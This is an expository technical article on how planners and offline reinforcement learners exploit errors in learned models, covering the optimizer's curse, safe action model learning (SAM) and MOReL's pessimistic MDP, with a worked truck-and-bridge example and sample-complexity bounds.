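# Conservative symbolic model learning and pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

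## Planning on a learned model, and how optimization finds its errors

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting where each action leads. A program that plans needs a model of its environment, which takes a situation and an action and returns the situation that follows. Engineers can write such a model by hand, but this is slow and takes expert knowledge, and for many environments nobody knows the rules well enough to write them down. A program can instead learn the model from records of past behaviour, such as patients' treatment histories or a robot's logged movements.

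A learned model contains errors, and a planner that searches it for the best plan tends to choose one that looks good because of an error. Symbolic planning, which describes the world in discrete facts, and reinforcement learning, which describes it in states, probabilities and rewards, both face this problem when they learn from a fixed log. To guard against it, symbolic planners can use only actions that are provably applicable given the data, and reinforcement learners can optimize a deliberately low estimate of value. We need to define the failure exactly before we can tell whether both remedies guard against the same one.

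### Facts, preconditions and effects

*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) uses a planning formalism in which a state gives each variable in a fixed list one value from a finite range. For example, the truck is at A and is empty. An action has preconditions, which are the values that must hold for it to be applicable, and effects, which are the values it sets. All other variables keep their values. The action model consists of the preconditions and effects of all the actions. A planning problem adds an initial state and a goal, which specifies values for some of the variables. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal, with each action applicable in the state where it is taken.

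Stern and Juba do not assume that an action model is available. Their planner receives trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions taken between them, all from successful runs that a human operator might have carried out. The planner may not experiment, because an experiment can fail. Their motivating case is a team of nano-robots delivering drugs inside a human body, where a failed plan probably leaves no opportunity to replan. The planner therefore has only positive examples to learn from, with no recorded case of an action failing.

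### Rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning starts from a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

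$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the return that a policy can expect from there onwards, and the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$. For the best policy, the Q-values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

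Many algorithms turn this equation into an update rule that corrects one value estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping. Model-free methods learn Q-values or a policy directly. Model-based methods first fit a dynamics model, a learned approximation of $T$, and then plan on it or train a policy inside it.

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner gets a fixed dataset of transitions collected by some behaviour policy and cannot interact with the environment before deployment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give health care as an example, since clinicians would not let a partly trained policy treat patients. Researchers compare offline methods on shared tasks with fixed datasets, many from the D4RL benchmark suite.

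Levine and colleagues attribute the difficulty of offline learning to the counterfactual questions it must answer. To improve on the logged behaviour, a policy must act differently, so the learner has to predict the results of actions that the log may not contain. The model is learned on one distribution of states and actions, but the optimized policy queries it on another. They illustrate the effect of this distributional shift with a theorem by Ross and colleagues about imitation. Suppose the learner receives the optimal action for every logged state and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes is $C + H^2\epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant, because one mistake can take the policy into unfamiliar states where nothing limits its error rate, and it may keep making mistakes until the end. If the learner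 can also collect correct answers in the states it visits itself, the bound falls to $C + H\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the second term falls from 100 to 1. The first bound is uninformative in this case, since a policy can't make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps.

An online learner would correct many of its model's errors by acting, since a wrong prediction leads it to states where it observes what actually happens. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) points out that an offline model cannot be corrected this way.

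### A truck, a bridge and two trajectories

A small example shows the failure in full. A truck is at A, B or C and is either empty or loaded. It starts empty at A, and the goal is to have it loaded at C. (Stern and Juba illustrate their own method with a similar domain of one truck, one package and three places.) Four actions exist:

| Action | Real preconditions | Effect | State in which the log shows it |
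|---|---|---|---|
| Load | truck at A | truck loaded | at A, empty |
| Bridge | truck at A, truck empty | truck at C | at A, empty |
| Road A–B | truck at A | truck at B | at A, loaded |
| Road B–C | truck at B | truck at C | at B, loaded |

The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the truck attempts an action whose real preconditions are not met, the action fails and the episode ends with a reward of 0.

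The log contains two trajectories. In the first, an empty truck at A takes Bridge and arrives at C, still empty. In the second, an empty truck at A takes Load, then Road A–B, then Road B–C, and arrives at C loaded. With six states and four actions, there are 24 state-action pairs, and the log contains four of them.

A learned model might predict the result of Bridge from the truck's location alone, so that Bridge always leads from A to C. This model reproduces every logged transition, but so does a model in which only empty trucks can cross. The log contains no attempts to cross with a loaded truck, so it can't be used to tell which model is right.

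A planner using the first model compares two plans for reaching the goal. Load followed by Bridge earns the reward of 10 on the second action, so its predicted value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Load followed by the two roads earns it on the third action, so its predicted value is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. The planner picks the bridge, but the loaded truck can't cross it in the real environment, so the real return is 0. The log covered every step of the road plan, and the prediction of 8.1 was exactly right.

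The direction of the model's error matters. If the learned model had wrongly treated Bridge as closed to all trucks, the planner would have taken the roads and collected 8.1, and nobody would have noticed the mistake. An error that makes a plan look worse than it is affects the result only if that plan was the best one, but an error that makes a bad plan look better than every good one leads the planner to choose the bad plan. Model exploitation is an optimizer's choice of a plan or policy whose high predicted value comes from an error in the learned model.

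The same mistake can arise without a dynamics model. By the equation for Q-values, the value of Load at the start is 0.9 times the highest Q-value available to a loaded truck at A. The log supports a value of 9 for Road A–B but has no entry for Bridge, so Bridge's value is whatever the learner's function extrapolates. If that value is 10, the maximum selects it, and bootstrapping carries the error back one step, giving Load a value of 9 instead of 8.1. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) draws this parallel, noting that a policy trained to maximize a value function exploits that function's largest errors, just as a policy trained on a learned model exploits the model's errors.

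### How selection makes unbiased estimates optimistic

An optimizer produces inflated predictions even from a model whose errors are unbiased, so the problem is not limited to cases like the truck's, where one could blame a bad rule for the bridge.

Suppose a planner compares $n$ plans that are all really worth 0. The model's estimate for each plan is its true value plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every single estimate is unbiased. The planner, however, reports the largest of them, and the expected value of that is

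$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The factor $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the probability that all the other plans score below $x$. There is no general closed formula for $m_n$, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways to compute it, gives accurate approximations and a simple upper bound, $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. The best-looking of 10 plans has an expected score of about 1.54. For 100 plans the figure is about 2.51, and for 1,000 about 3.24. In each case the chosen plan is really worth 0, so the whole of its score is error.

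The inflation grows slowly with the number of plans. Four actions over ten steps allow 1,048,576 sequences, yet the upper bound is only about 5.3. The inflation grows much faster with the size of the errors, because $m_n$ is proportional to their standard deviation. Among ten plans through thinly covered regions, with errors of standard deviation 3, the best-looking has an expected score of about 4.6. The best-looking of 1,000 plans with errors of standard deviation 1 has an expected score of only 3.24. A search that picks the highest score will therefore tend to choose plans in regions with little data, even without any preference for risk.

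The calculation is idealized and overstates the effect by treating errors as independent. Plans that share steps also share errors, and a shared error raises all their estimated values equally, so it does not affect which plan is chosen. Real plans also differ in true value, and if one is better than the others by many standard deviations, the planner will find it despite the noise. The direction of the bias does not depend on the normal distribution. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to derive it for any procedure that picks the decision with the best score on a sample. The paper calls the effect the Optimizer's Curse, after Smith and Winkler (2006), and relates it to overfitting.

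Careful statistical practice does not reliably remove the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate on average, stable and calibrated, the historical data come from randomly assigned treatments, and the analyst splits the sample. The treatment the model ranks first still achieves nothing, because optimizing the treatment moves it to a region where data are sparse and the model is much less accurate. The construction is stylized, but the same problem occurs in the truck example, where the model is correct on every logged step and wrong on the one step the planner chooses.

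### Reversed rankings and the planning horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines two transition models as exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders. The truck example meets this definition because the bridge plan scores higher than the alternative in the learned model (9 to 8.1) but lower in the real environment (0 to 8.1). Since the definition depends on the ordering of policies, a model can have small prediction errors and still be exploitable.

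Under this definition, exploitation is nearly unavoidable. The paper proves that on any policy set containing an open region (a policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it), two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result also holds when the search is confined to nearly optimal policies. However, the theorem establishes only that the models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The reversal may be tiny, and the optimizer may never come near it.

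For that reason the paper also measures the size of a reversal. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two models over all state-action pairs, that is, the biggest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds $\varepsilon$ in both models as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

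For a very good model with $\delta = 0.001$, the formula rules out reversals larger than about 0.09 when the discount is 0.9 and the maximum return is 10. When the discount is 0.99 and the maximum return is 100, it rules out only reversals larger than about 9. Making the horizon ten times longer therefore raises the bound from just under 1% of the maximum return to about 9%.

Because $\delta$ is the maximum error over all pairs, the truck's learned model has $\delta = 1$ even though it is completely wrong about one pair and right about all the others. The formula then guarantees almost nothing beyond planning a single step ahead. $\delta$ is also hard to determine offline, because the learner can estimate its model's error on the pairs in the log but has no direct measurement of the missing ones.

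Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) state in *MOReL* that a dataset that does not span all states and actions is unlikely to yield a model that is accurate everywhere. A planner without safeguards may then overestimate rewards in the parts the data does not cover. They cite an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that simply fitting a model to offline data and planning on it can produce a policy arbitrarily far from the best one.

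Worst cases don't show how often planners exploit model errors, and the measurements are mixed. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) compared planning on learned neural networks with planning on the true dynamics of simulated systems. For most systems, the reward was only slightly lower with the learned model, but the learned models, unlike the true one, often overestimated it. In one system, the planner found an action sequence that bypassed a collision in the learned model. The error appeared during search, near an abrupt change in the dynamics, and representing the contact was not the model's main difficulty. Average prediction error was a poor guide to planning performance, and ensembles of separately trained models were not enough to prevent exploitation.

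*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a milder case on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated control task, where predicted and actual returns differed little over three training seeds and ten test episodes per seed. The paper attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step from the state the agent has actually reached. That agrees with the horizon formula, but the result covers only one task, and the paper acknowledges that models of other environments may be less accurate. Replanning also helps only if the agent can recover from its first mistake, which the truck at the bridge cannot do.

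Another response is to use information from outside the log. *RENEW* (2026), which still treats the exploitation of learned world models as an open problem, has people judge trajectories and uses their preferences to correct the dynamics model directly, without new demonstrations. The method targets coarse violations that people notice immediately. But if a loaded truck crosses a bridge in violation of its weight limit, a person who doesn't know the limit would have no reason to mark the trajectory as wrong.

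## SAM: actions allowed only where the data prove them applicable

Safe action model learning (SAM) learns a model that allows an action only in states where the recorded trajectories prove it applicable. In those states, the model predicts the next state exactly. A planner using this model won't send a loaded truck over a bridge, for example, unless the data prove that the truck can cross. Stern and Juba published the first version in 2017. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) named the method and extended it to actions with parameters.

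### What the trajectories prove about an action

The learner cuts each trajectory into triplets $\langle s, a, s' \rangle$, where $s$ is the state before the action (the pre-state) and $s'$ the state after it (the post-state). It treats a state as a set of assignments, such as "truck at A" and "truck empty". Let $\mathcal{T}(a)$ be the set of all triplets that contain action $a$. The real preconditions $pre(a)$ and the real effects $eff(a)$ then lie within these bounds:

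$$\emptyset \subseteq pre(a) \subseteq \bigcap_{\langle s,a,s'\rangle \in \mathcal{T}(a)} s$$

$$\bigcup_{\langle s,a,s'\rangle \in \mathcal{T}(a)} s' \setminus s \;\subseteq\; eff(a) \;\subseteq \bigcap_{\langle s,a,s'\rangle \in \mathcal{T}(a)} s'$$

Every logged action succeeded, so its real preconditions held in every pre-state. An assignment missing from even one pre-state therefore can't be a precondition, which makes the assignments common to all the pre-states the upper bound. The lower bound is the empty set, because the pre-states may share all of those assignments by coincidence. Any assignment that is new in a post-state must be an effect, because only the action changes the state in this formalism. An effect always holds after the action, so an assignment missing from even one post-state can't be an effect.

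Juba and colleagues restate the bounds as three rules:

1. An assignment absent from a pre-state is not a precondition.
2. An assignment absent from a post-state is not an effect.
3. An assignment present in a post-state but absent from its pre-state is an effect.

An action model fits the log if and only if it obeys these rules. The learning algorithm starts by giving each action every possible assignment as a precondition and no effects. For each triplet, it then deletes the preconditions that don't hold in the pre-state and adds every change as an effect. It doesn't need rule 2, because it starts with no effects to delete. An action that never appears in the log keeps all its starting preconditions, which contradict each other (the truck would have to be at both A and B), so it is never applicable.

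The result is an ordinary planning problem with the same variables, initial state and goal as the original. Its actions are those in the log, with the largest possible preconditions and the smallest possible effects. Any standard planner can solve it without modification, since all the caution is built into the model.

For the truck, the two logged trajectories give this model:

| Action | Learned preconditions | Learned effect | Compared with the real action |
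|---|---|---|---|
| Load | truck at A, truck empty | truck loaded | too strict |
| Bridge | truck at A, truck empty | truck at C | correct |
| Road A–B | truck at A, truck loaded | truck at B | too strict |
| Road B–C | truck at B, truck loaded | truck at C | too strict |

After Load, the truck is at A and loaded. Bridge is not applicable in that state, so the planner can only take the roads. It returns the plan Load, Road A–B, Road B–C with a predicted value of 8.1, and the truck actually earns 8.1.

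The model also wrongly forbids an empty truck on Road A–B. If asked to bring an empty truck to B, the planner would report that no plan exists. The log contains one crossing each of Road A–B and Bridge, so the evidence for this false restriction is as strong as the evidence for the true one on Bridge. A learner that dropped one restriction on that evidence would have to drop the other. Adding a third trajectory, in which an empty truck drives from A to B, removes the false restriction. The two pre-states of Road A–B now share only "truck at A", which becomes the sole precondition. Road B–C keeps its false restriction until the log also includes an empty truck crossing it.

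With so few variables, the learned model allows only the logged state-action pairs, but in larger domains it allows many more. If a state has 20 yes/no variables and an action appears in two states that differ in ten of them, the learner drops those ten from the preconditions and allows the action in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. Some of these may look quite unlike either logged state. This step relies on the assumption that preconditions are a plain list of required values. If the action succeeded with a variable at both values, that variable can't be on the list.

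### The proof that every predicted step is real

Stern and Juba call an action model $M'$ safe with respect to the real model $M$ if every action applicable in a state according to $M'$ is also applicable in that state according to $M$ and leads to the same next state in both models. They prove that the learned model is always safe in this sense.

Applicability follows from the first bound. The learned preconditions include all the real ones, so any state that satisfies the learned preconditions also satisfies the real ones.

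Wherever the learned model allows an action, it predicts the next state correctly, even though the learned effects may be incomplete. Every learned effect is real, because the action made that change in the log. If the action never changed a variable in the log, the model predicts that the variable keeps its value. This is right if the action has no effect on the variable. If the action actually sets the variable to some value $v$, then the variable equalled $v$ in every post-state and, since the action never changed it, in every pre-state too. So $v$ is in the intersection of the pre-states, which makes it a learned precondition. The model therefore allows the action only where the variable already equals $v$, and there the action leaves it unchanged.

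Suppose the bridge tips any cargo into the river, so Bridge also has the effect "truck empty". The learner can't detect this from the log, because the only truck that crossed was empty before and after. The learned model omits this effect but still makes no false predictions, because it allows only empty trucks to cross.

A sequence of correct steps is itself correct, so any plan that is valid in the learned model reaches its goal in the real environment. This property is called soundness. It holds with certainty after any number of trajectories, even one, regardless of how the operator chose which plans to run.

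The proof assumes that the learner observes every variable in every state without noise, that actions have deterministic effects, and that each action's precondition is a conjunction, meaning a list of values that all have to hold. If the bridge were open to trucks that are empty or have a permit, the intersection rule could drop both requirements and let through a loaded truck with no permit. Juba and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable in video games and in warehouses with reliable sensors. Later algorithms in the family relax some of them. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) handles effects that depend on the state, *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) handles numeric conditions, and another version handles random effects.

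### Why search finds no error to exploit

A safe model contains no plan whose predicted value is too high. Each valid plan passes through the same states in the model as in reality, so any value that depends on the states and actions along the way is the same in both. If $\Pi_S$ is the set of plans that are valid in the safe model, $\hat{J}$ the predicted value and $J$ the real one, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_S} \hat{J}(\pi) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_S} J(\pi) \le \max_{\pi} J(\pi).$$

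The model's predictions have no error here, so the planner can choose the best of any number of plans without overestimating the value that plan will achieve.

The model can therefore err only by leaving out actions that would work. If the bridge could carry loaded trucks, the planner would still take the roads and earn 8.1 instead of 9. In other problems it might find no plan at all. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability in a way that includes this omission, because a model without the crossing ranks the bridge plan below the roads, the reverse of the true order. But the reversal leaves the planner only 0.9 short of what it could have earned.

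### The cautious end of the models that fit the log

The log usually fits many action models. For Bridge, the bounds allow four sets of preconditions (none, "truck at A", "truck empty", or both) and two sets of effects ("truck at C", with or without "truck empty"), which makes eight possible descriptions. The other three actions also have eight each, so $8^4 = 4{,}096$ action models fit the two trajectories. These include the real model and the one that led to the loaded truck being sent over the bridge.

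Many learning algorithms return a single model that fits the data, but Juba and colleagues point out that such a model is not necessarily safe. For example, a model with correct effects but no preconditions fits every log of successful actions, and a planner that uses it may attempt any action in any state.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) describes the whole set of models that fit the data using version spaces. This technique, by Tom Mitchell, represents all hypotheses that agree with the examples by storing only the most cautious and the most optimistic ones, since the rest lie in between. The most cautious model has the largest possible preconditions and the smallest possible effects, and it is the SAM model. Aineto and Scala prove that its transitions are exactly those on which all the fitting models agree. Since one of the fitting models is the real one,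 these transitions must be real.

For every precondition that SAM keeps, some model that fits the trajectories has an action that really requires it. If that model is the true one, dropping the precondition would allow the action in states where it is not applicable. Juba and colleagues use this argument to prove that the SAM model is the least restrictive one that can be proved safe from the trajectories.

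The optimistic model allows an action wherever any model that fits the data would allow it, and includes every outcome that any of those models predicts. In the truck example, it allows Bridge from every state, and a loaded truck may arrive at C either loaded or empty. A plan found in the optimistic model may fail, but if the model contains no plan, none exists. Plans found in the safe model always work, but it may contain no plan even when one exists.

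Records of failed actions would help only the optimistic model. A logged failure of a loaded truck to cross the bridge from A would rule out the four descriptions of Bridge that allow that crossing, but it wouldn't change the SAM model, which already forbids it. If the log contains only successes, the lower bound on the preconditions stays at the empty set, so the learner can't tell from the log whether its model is complete.

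### How many trajectories are enough

No finite log can guarantee that the safe model solves every solvable problem, if only because some action might never appear in it. Stern and Juba prove a statistical guarantee instead, called approximate completeness. They assume a fixed, unknown distribution over problems, each of which comes with a trajectory that solves it. The distribution can be anything, including the habits of a human expert or the output of a sophisticated planning program. The learner sees $m$ independent draws and then has to solve a new problem from the same distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it will fail on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of such problems, provided that

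$$m \ge \frac{(2 \ln d)\,|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X| + \log_2 \frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|X|$ the number of state variables and $d$ the largest number of values that any variable can take. The truck's domain has four actions and two variables, and the location has three values. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 820 trajectories. Making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller raises this only to about 1,400, but making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller raises it to about 82,000.

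The proof considers the trajectory that the operator would have produced for the new problem. If the learned model allows every step, that trajectory is a plan the planner can find. The model may block a step because the action never appeared in the log. Actions that appear in fewer than $\epsilon/(2|A|)$ of all trajectories together affect at most $\epsilon/2$ of the problems. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, every more common action is in the log.

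The model may also block a step because its learned preconditions are too strict. Suppose some set of preconditions would block a step in at least $\epsilon/2$ of trajectories. The learner can output that set only if none of the $m$ logged trajectories contains such a step, which happens with probability at most $(1-\epsilon/2)^m$. Stern and Juba sum this bound over all the sets of preconditions the learner could output. They count $d^{|X||A|}$ such sets, leaving out those that ignore a variable.

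For the truck, we can do the two calculations separately and include the missing preconditions, which gives twelve possibilities per action. Seeing all the common actions takes 407 trajectories, and ruling out the preconditions that are too strict takes 273. The same trajectories serve both purposes, so 407 are enough. About half of the 820 trajectories are unnecessary and result from combining both requirements into one formula.

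The guarantee applies only to problems like those in the log, so it covers only easy problems if those were all the operator could solve. An answer of "no plan" is also weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable. Suppose that 90% of problems are solvable and that the planner solves 90% of those. It then returns plans for 81% of all problems and "no plan" for the other 19%. Solvable problems make up 9 of those 19 percentage points, so nearly half of the "no plan" answers would be wrong.

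### Why planners need far fewer in practice

Stern and Juba's original algorithm learns about each concrete action separately. It learns nothing about driving from B to C by observing a drive from A to B, and with 100 locations there are 9,900 such moves for each truck. Juba and colleagues avoid this by learning lifted actions, which are templates with parameters, such as Move(truck, from, to). The learner refines the same template whenever any truck drives anywhere, and can apply it to trucks and places that don't appear in the log.

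Their bound has no term for the number of objects. It is

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left((2 \ln 3)\,N + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $N$ counts the ways in which the domain's types of fact can refer to the parameters of its actions. In their small delivery domain, with one truck, one package and three locations, $N$ is 6, and 324 trajectories suffice for $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$. The 2017 formula would give about 5,900 for the ten concrete actions in that domain. In their worked example, though, the algorithm recovers the real model from three trajectories.

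The lifted version also assumes that different parameters of an action always stand for different objects. If the same object fills both parameters of a logged action and some property becomes true of that object, the learner can't tell whether the action changes its first parameter, its second, or both. An extended version of the algorithm then allows the action on two different objects only where every possibility gives the same result. The extension is still safe, but the model it produces for the planner can be exponentially large.

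Juba and colleagues tested the lifted algorithm on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, all of which satisfy the assumption about parameters. They generated trajectories by solving problems with the real action model, then gave the learner one triplet at a time until its model was equivalent to the real one. The learner never needed more than two trajectories, and it needed the second only in Parking. The number of triplets ranged from 1 in a sliding-tile puzzle to 72 in the largest Parking problem. FAMA, an earlier algorithm without a safety guarantee, never needed fewer triplets than SAM. On the largest Floortile problem, SAM needed 16 and FAMA 52.

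Much of the gap between two trajectories and several hundred arises because the bound must hold for every distribution, including one in which an essential action appears once in a hundred runs, and for every set of preconditions the formalism permits. The bound also treats a trajectory as a single draw, although a long one may show the same action dozens of times in varied states and eliminate several false preconditions at each step. Competition domains are far from the worst case because their actions have few parameters and their plans use most actions repeatedly.

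The experiment was easier than a real application in one respect: the researchers could stop when the learned model matched the real one, but a user with only a log has no real model to compare against. Aineto and Scala also found that learning speed depends on how the domain describes its actions. In the four competition domains, new problems stopped adding distinct examples after the second, much as in the 2021 results. When they added superfluous parameters to the actions, which gives the learner many more facts to rule out, the number of distinct examples rose by a factor of 10 to 30. An engineer who doesn't know which objects matter to an action would be in a similar position.

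### Keeping an optimistic model beside the safe one

An agent that can tolerate some failures can use both the most restrictive and the most permissive models that fit the data. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents NOAM, an algorithm that learns while acting in domains where states include quantities such as an inventory count. NOAM first looks for a plan in the safe model, turns to an optimistic model only if it finds none, and explores if that also fails.

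Mordoch and colleagues directly measured model exploitation in symbolic planning. After 80 training problems in each of nine domains, they solved test problems with the safe model alone and with the optimistic model alone. In Driverlog, a delivery domain, the planner solved every problem with the optimistic model and 53% with the safe one, running out of time on the rest. The safe model's longer preconditions may make the search harder. In Pogo, a crafting task from the game Minecraft, the planner solved 81% of problems with the safe model and 24% with the optimistic one. For the other 76%, the plan it found with the optimistic model contained an inapplicable action.

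The optimistic model for Pogo led the planner to an invalid plan in three out of four problems, even though the model's precision rounds to 1.00. When it allowed an action in a test state, the action was almost always applicable. But the test states came from correct plans and random actions, whereas the planner searched for any route to the goal, including routes that relied on the model's few errors.

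The safe model also limits what the agent can learn during training. A plan made from it contains only actions that the agent already knows will succeed, so executing it provides no new information about when they apply. In two domains, a variant of NOAM without the safe model solved more of the training problems than the full algorithm, which Mordoch and colleagues attribute to the information gained from riskier plans.

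## MOReL: a learned model with its unknown region closed off

SAM needs states made of discrete facts and actions whose outcomes never vary, and a walking robot has neither. Its state is a list of joint angles and velocities that hardly ever repeats exactly, so a learner has to estimate where each action leads. MOReL (Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning), which Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020, applies similar caution in this setting. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones, then changes the learned model so that every unknown pair leads to a dead end with a very low reward. An ordinary planner can then use the changed model without further safeguards.

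### Building the pessimistic process

MOReL begins by fitting a dynamics model $\hat{P}(s'|s,a)$ to the logged transitions. Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, although a learner could estimate that from data too. Since the fitted model may be badly wrong far from the data, MOReL next needs a detector that marks where to trust it:

$$U^{\alpha}(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{known} & \text{if } D_{TV}\big(\hat{P}(\cdot|s,a),\, P(\cdot|s,a)\big) \le \alpha \text{ can be guaranteed} \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

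Here $P$ is the real transition rule and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair is known only if the model's probability for every set of next states is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the real one. Without this guarantee, a pair is unknown even if the model happens to predict its next state correctly. According to Kidambi and colleagues, the guarantee depends on how much data lies near the pair and on how the learner represents states. For example, a representation based on physics may justify predictions further from the data.

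MOReL uses the detector's output to build a new Markov decision process, the pessimistic MDP, which adds a state called HALT that no action can leave. Every unknown state-action pair leads to HALT with probability 1, while known pairs follow the learned model $\hat{P}$. The reward is $-\kappa$ for each step in HALT and the ordinary $r(s,a)$ for every other step.

Finally, a planner searches for the best policy in this process. It can be any planning or policy optimization method, and it may start from a policy that imitates the logged behaviour.

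In the truck example every outcome is certain, so the model's error on a pair is either 0 or 1, and any $\alpha$ below 1 gives the same division. Some models that fit the log let a loaded truck cross the bridge and others don't. No guarantee is possible, so an ideal detector marks that crossing as unknown. Let $\kappa$ be 10, the size of the largest reward. Load followed by Bridge then earns nothing for two steps and $-10$ on every step after that, which adds up to $-10 \times 0.9^2/(1-0.9) = -81$. The road plan keeps its value of 8.1, and the planner takes the roads. (Kidambi and colleagues' prose also charges the penalty for the unknown step itself, which would lower the total to $-90$.)

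Two earlier online algorithms, E3 and R-MAX (both from 2002), also separate the known from the unknown, but they do so for exploration. R-MAX gives unknown pairs the highest possible reward so that the agent tries them. An offline learner can't try anything before deployment, so MOReL penalizes unknown pairs instead.

### How value in the process relates to real value

Suppose all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and set $\kappa = R$. Kidambi and colleagues prove that every policy $\pi$ satisfies two inequalities. Writing $J(\pi, \hat{M}_p)$ for its value in the pessimistic process and $J(\pi, M)$ for its real value,

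$$J(\pi,\hat{M}_p) \le J(\pi,M) + \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat{\rho}_0) + \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

$$J(\pi,\hat{M}_p) \ge J(\pi,M) - \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat{\rho}_0) - \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha - \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big].$$

The term with $\rho_0$ and $\hat{\rho}_0$ accounts for the difference between the real distribution of starting states and the one estimated from the log. It shrinks towards zero as the log grows.

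The term with $\alpha$ covers the model's error inside the known region. The proof runs the policy in the model and in reality side by side. At each known step the two runs can stay together with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so after $t$ steps they have separated with probability at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. Once they separate, their rewards can differ by up to $2R$ at each step. Summing over all steps puts $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator, so the bound is very sensitive to the horizon. With $R = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the term is 1.8 for a discount factor of 0.9, where returns range from $-10$ to 10. For a discount factor of 0.99, returns range from $-100$ to 100 and the term is 198, nearly the full width of that range. Reducing it to about 2 would require an $\alpha$ of 0.0001.

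In the last term, $T$ is the step at which the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. If the policy never does, $T$ is infinite and the term is zero. From step $T$ onwards, the pessimistic process gives a reward of $-R$ at every step, while the real environment might give as much as $R$. Discounting shrinks the resulting gap of $2R/(1-\gamma)$ more the later the policy enters the unknown region. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $R = 1$, entering at step 100 adds about 73 to the bound, and entering at step 500 adds only about 1.3.

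This last term appears only in the lower inequality, so unknown pairs can make a policy look worse than it is but not better. The upper inequality holds for all policies at once, so the cap on overestimation is the same whether a planner compares two policies or a million. Without such a cap, selecting among noisy estimates produces overestimation that grows with the number of candidates.

The price is that MOReL may miss a good policy that passes through the unknown region. If the planner comes within $\epsilon_\pi$ of the best policy in the pessimistic process, its policy falls short of the truly best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

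$$\epsilon_\pi + \frac{4R}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat{\rho}_0) + \frac{4\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T^*}\big],$$

where $T^*$ is the step at which $\pi^*$ enters the unknown region. The same derivation works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$. Up to the error terms, then, MOReL does at least as well as every policy that stays among known pairs. With enough data this includes the behaviour policy that produced the log. Kidambi and colleagues prove this for environments with finitely many states, with high probability and with an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of trajectories $n$. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. SAM's soundness, by contrast, holds with certainty after a single one.

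No algorithm can completely eliminate the loss from unknown pairs. To prove this, Kidambi and colleagues construct a row of states with three actions in each and a reward only in the last state. The log contains the right action for the first state but no useful data on the states in between, so any policy learned from it must guess in those states and takes a very long time to reach the reward. For discount factors of 0.95 and above, the loss matches MOReL's worst-case loss up to a logarithmic factor.

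### HALT as an unmet precondition

HALT plays the same role as an unmet precondition in SAM. When a plan takes an unsupported step, the model moves to HALT and stays there, so the plan gains nothing from what the step was meant to achieve. In the truck example, an ideal detector that cannot generalize marks as unknown the same 20 of the 24 state-action pairs that SAM forbids.

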